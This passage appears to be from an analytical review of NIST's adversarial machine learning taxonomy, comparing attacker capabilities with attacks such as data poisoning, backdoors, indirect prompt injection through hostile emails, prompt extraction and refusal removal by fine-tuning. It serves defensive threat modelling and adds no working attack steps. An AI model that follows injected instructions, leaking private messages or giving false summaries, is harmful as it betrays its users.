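| Capabilities needed | Attacks on predictive AI | Attacks on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning | Data poisoning, including backdoors and targeted poisoning |
| Training data control and label limit | Clean-label poisoning | None listed |
| Training and testing data control | Backdoor poisoning | None listed |
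| Training and testing data control, and label limit | Clean-label backdoor | None listed |
| Source code control | Backdoor poisoning by another route | None listed |
| Model control | Model poisoning | Model poisoning, fine-tuning circumvention |
| Testing data control | Evasion | None listed |
| Query access | Black-box evasion, energy-latency attacks, many privacy attacks | Direct prompting attacks, prompt extraction, model extraction |
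| Resource control | None listed | Indirect prompt injection |

The same attack can appear in several circles because an attacker may use it for different purposes. For instance, a hostile email might make the assistant stop working, give a false summary or send out private messages, and the capability in each case is resource control.

A defender can also use the mapping in reverse, to see which attacks remain after removing a capability. If a mail provider stops strangers from choosing labels, they have to switch from data poisoning to clean-label poisoning, which probably takes more samples. Removing strangers' query access stops them from extracting a model through its interface, but it doesn't stop them from sending hostile emails, because they don't need an account to do that.

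According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. They need both because the attacker has to put the trigger in the poisoned samples, so that the model learns it, and later in an input, to set it off. Targeted poisoning doesn't need control of testing data, because the attacker picks an input in advance and leaves it unaltered, and evasion doesn't need control of training data, because the attacker alters an input to a model that somebody else trained honestly.

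The claim has two kinds of exceptions. The code backdoor and the malicious model don't require control of the victim's training data, and some triggers, such as the "anthropic" file paths that Hu and colleagues used, may occur without the attacker's help. If the poisoned pages used a trigger like this, their only entry on the predictive list would be training data control. The list would then separate them from the chosen-label backdoor but group them with refusal removal, so the total would still be 27.

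One of NIST's own examples raises a problem with the word "only". Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its spam classifier, so that their later malicious emails would go undetected (Vassilev et al.). They wrote both some of the training samples and the later inputs, yet NIST's account mentions no trigger. Whether they needed testing data control depends on whether writing a new email counts as altering a sample. If it does, this attack is a counterexample to NIST's claim. If it doesn't, the claim holds, but the hostile email no longer belongs on the predictive list.

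NIST's text on generative AI links poisoning only to training data control, which leaves out how a backdoor's trigger reaches the model. A user can type the trigger, or a stranger can put it in a document that the assistant retrieves, so a backdoor attacker may also need query access or resource control. Someone who relied on NIST's link could overlook detecting triggers at runtime, which Vassilev and colleagues themselves list among the proposed defences.

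The 2025 edition also has an index that numbers each attack, but its categories don't always match the diagrams. The clean-label backdoor has a number for predictive AI but is missing from the generative part. Fine-tuning circumvention is in the generative diagram and the definition of model control but has no number in the index, so a company using the numbers to log incidents couldn't record refusal removal exactly. Model poisoning has three numbers for predictive AI, under availability, integrity and supply chain attacks, while clean-label poisoning has one number that appears under two goals. Counting incidents by number would therefore split model poisoning three ways and combine clean-label poisoning attacks that have different goals.

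### What later authors kept

Other papers have adapted NIST's capabilities to their own subjects. *SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 articles on attacks and defences from security and AI venues. It lists training data control, model control, testing data control and query access, with definitions close to NIST's. The label limit is sensibly placed in a remark under training data control. Source code control is omitted without explanation. Applied to the eight attacks, this list would separate 20 pairs, seven fewer than NIST's predictive list. The seven pairs it fails to separate all include the code backdoor.

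They also add explanation access, the ability to see the explanations that some medical systems give for their outputs. An attacker can use these to improve other attacks or attack the explanations themselves. For example, if a system highlights the part of an X-ray that determined its diagnosis, an attacker learns where to alter the image. NIST cites related evidence from malware detection, where Severi and co-authors used explanation techniques to design clean-label backdoors with small triggers. NIST could include explanations under query access, since its definition of query access for generative AI already allows for answers of varying detail. A separate entry makes it easier for a hospital to consider who sees the explanations, since they may not be the same people who submit cases.

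Chang and colleagues assign capabilities to people, which NIST doesn't do. Doctors and nurses typically have query access and testing data control. Patients usually have no access to the system, but in telemedicine they may supply their own data, and some have a motive to falsify it, such as moving up a waiting list for surgery. Companies that host a hospital's models may have anything from training data control to model control. A hospital can use this to check a list of capabilities against its staff and suppliers, although people who collude can combine their capabilities.

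*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) keeps all six capabilities from NIST's 2023 draft. It presents "type of control" as one of eight ways others have classified attacks, alongside purpose, attacker's knowledge and stage of the life cycle. It treats the capabilities as kinds of attack, so the label limit, a restriction on an attacker, becomes "label limit attacks". Although the paper is about language models, it omits resource control because the 2023 draft predates NIST's separate list for generative AI.

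Mansour Bahar and Wazan don't use the attacker's type of control in their own analysis. They sorted 56 attacks on language models by purpose into seven groups of eight, one of which combines poisoning, Trojans and backdoors. All five backdoors in the comparison above would go into that group. Another group contains both direct and indirect prompt injection, which resource control was meant to distinguish. Three language models then scored the attacks on four existing scales for software vulnerabilities, and the researchers reviewed the reasoning. The scores varied little between attacks, which they attribute to factors in the scales that suit conventional software better than language models. They didn't test whether recording the attacker's type of control would make the scores vary more.

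NIST's lead author doesn't always use the full lists. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a presentation on the 2025 edition, names four capabilities: control over the training set, model control, source code control and query access. These match neither of the edition's lists. They include source code control, which the generative list lacks, and leave out resource control, which that list includes, as well as testing data control and the label limit. A slide has little room, and the presentation discusses indirect prompt injection elsewhere. The four capabilities separate 17 of the 28 pairs, the same number as the generative list, but they have no entry for the hostile email, whereas the generative list has none for the code backdoor.

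Chang and colleagues, Mansour Bahar and Wazan, and Vassilev all keep training data control, model control and query access. Those three alone would separate 11 pairs and have no entry for the code backdoor or the hostile email.
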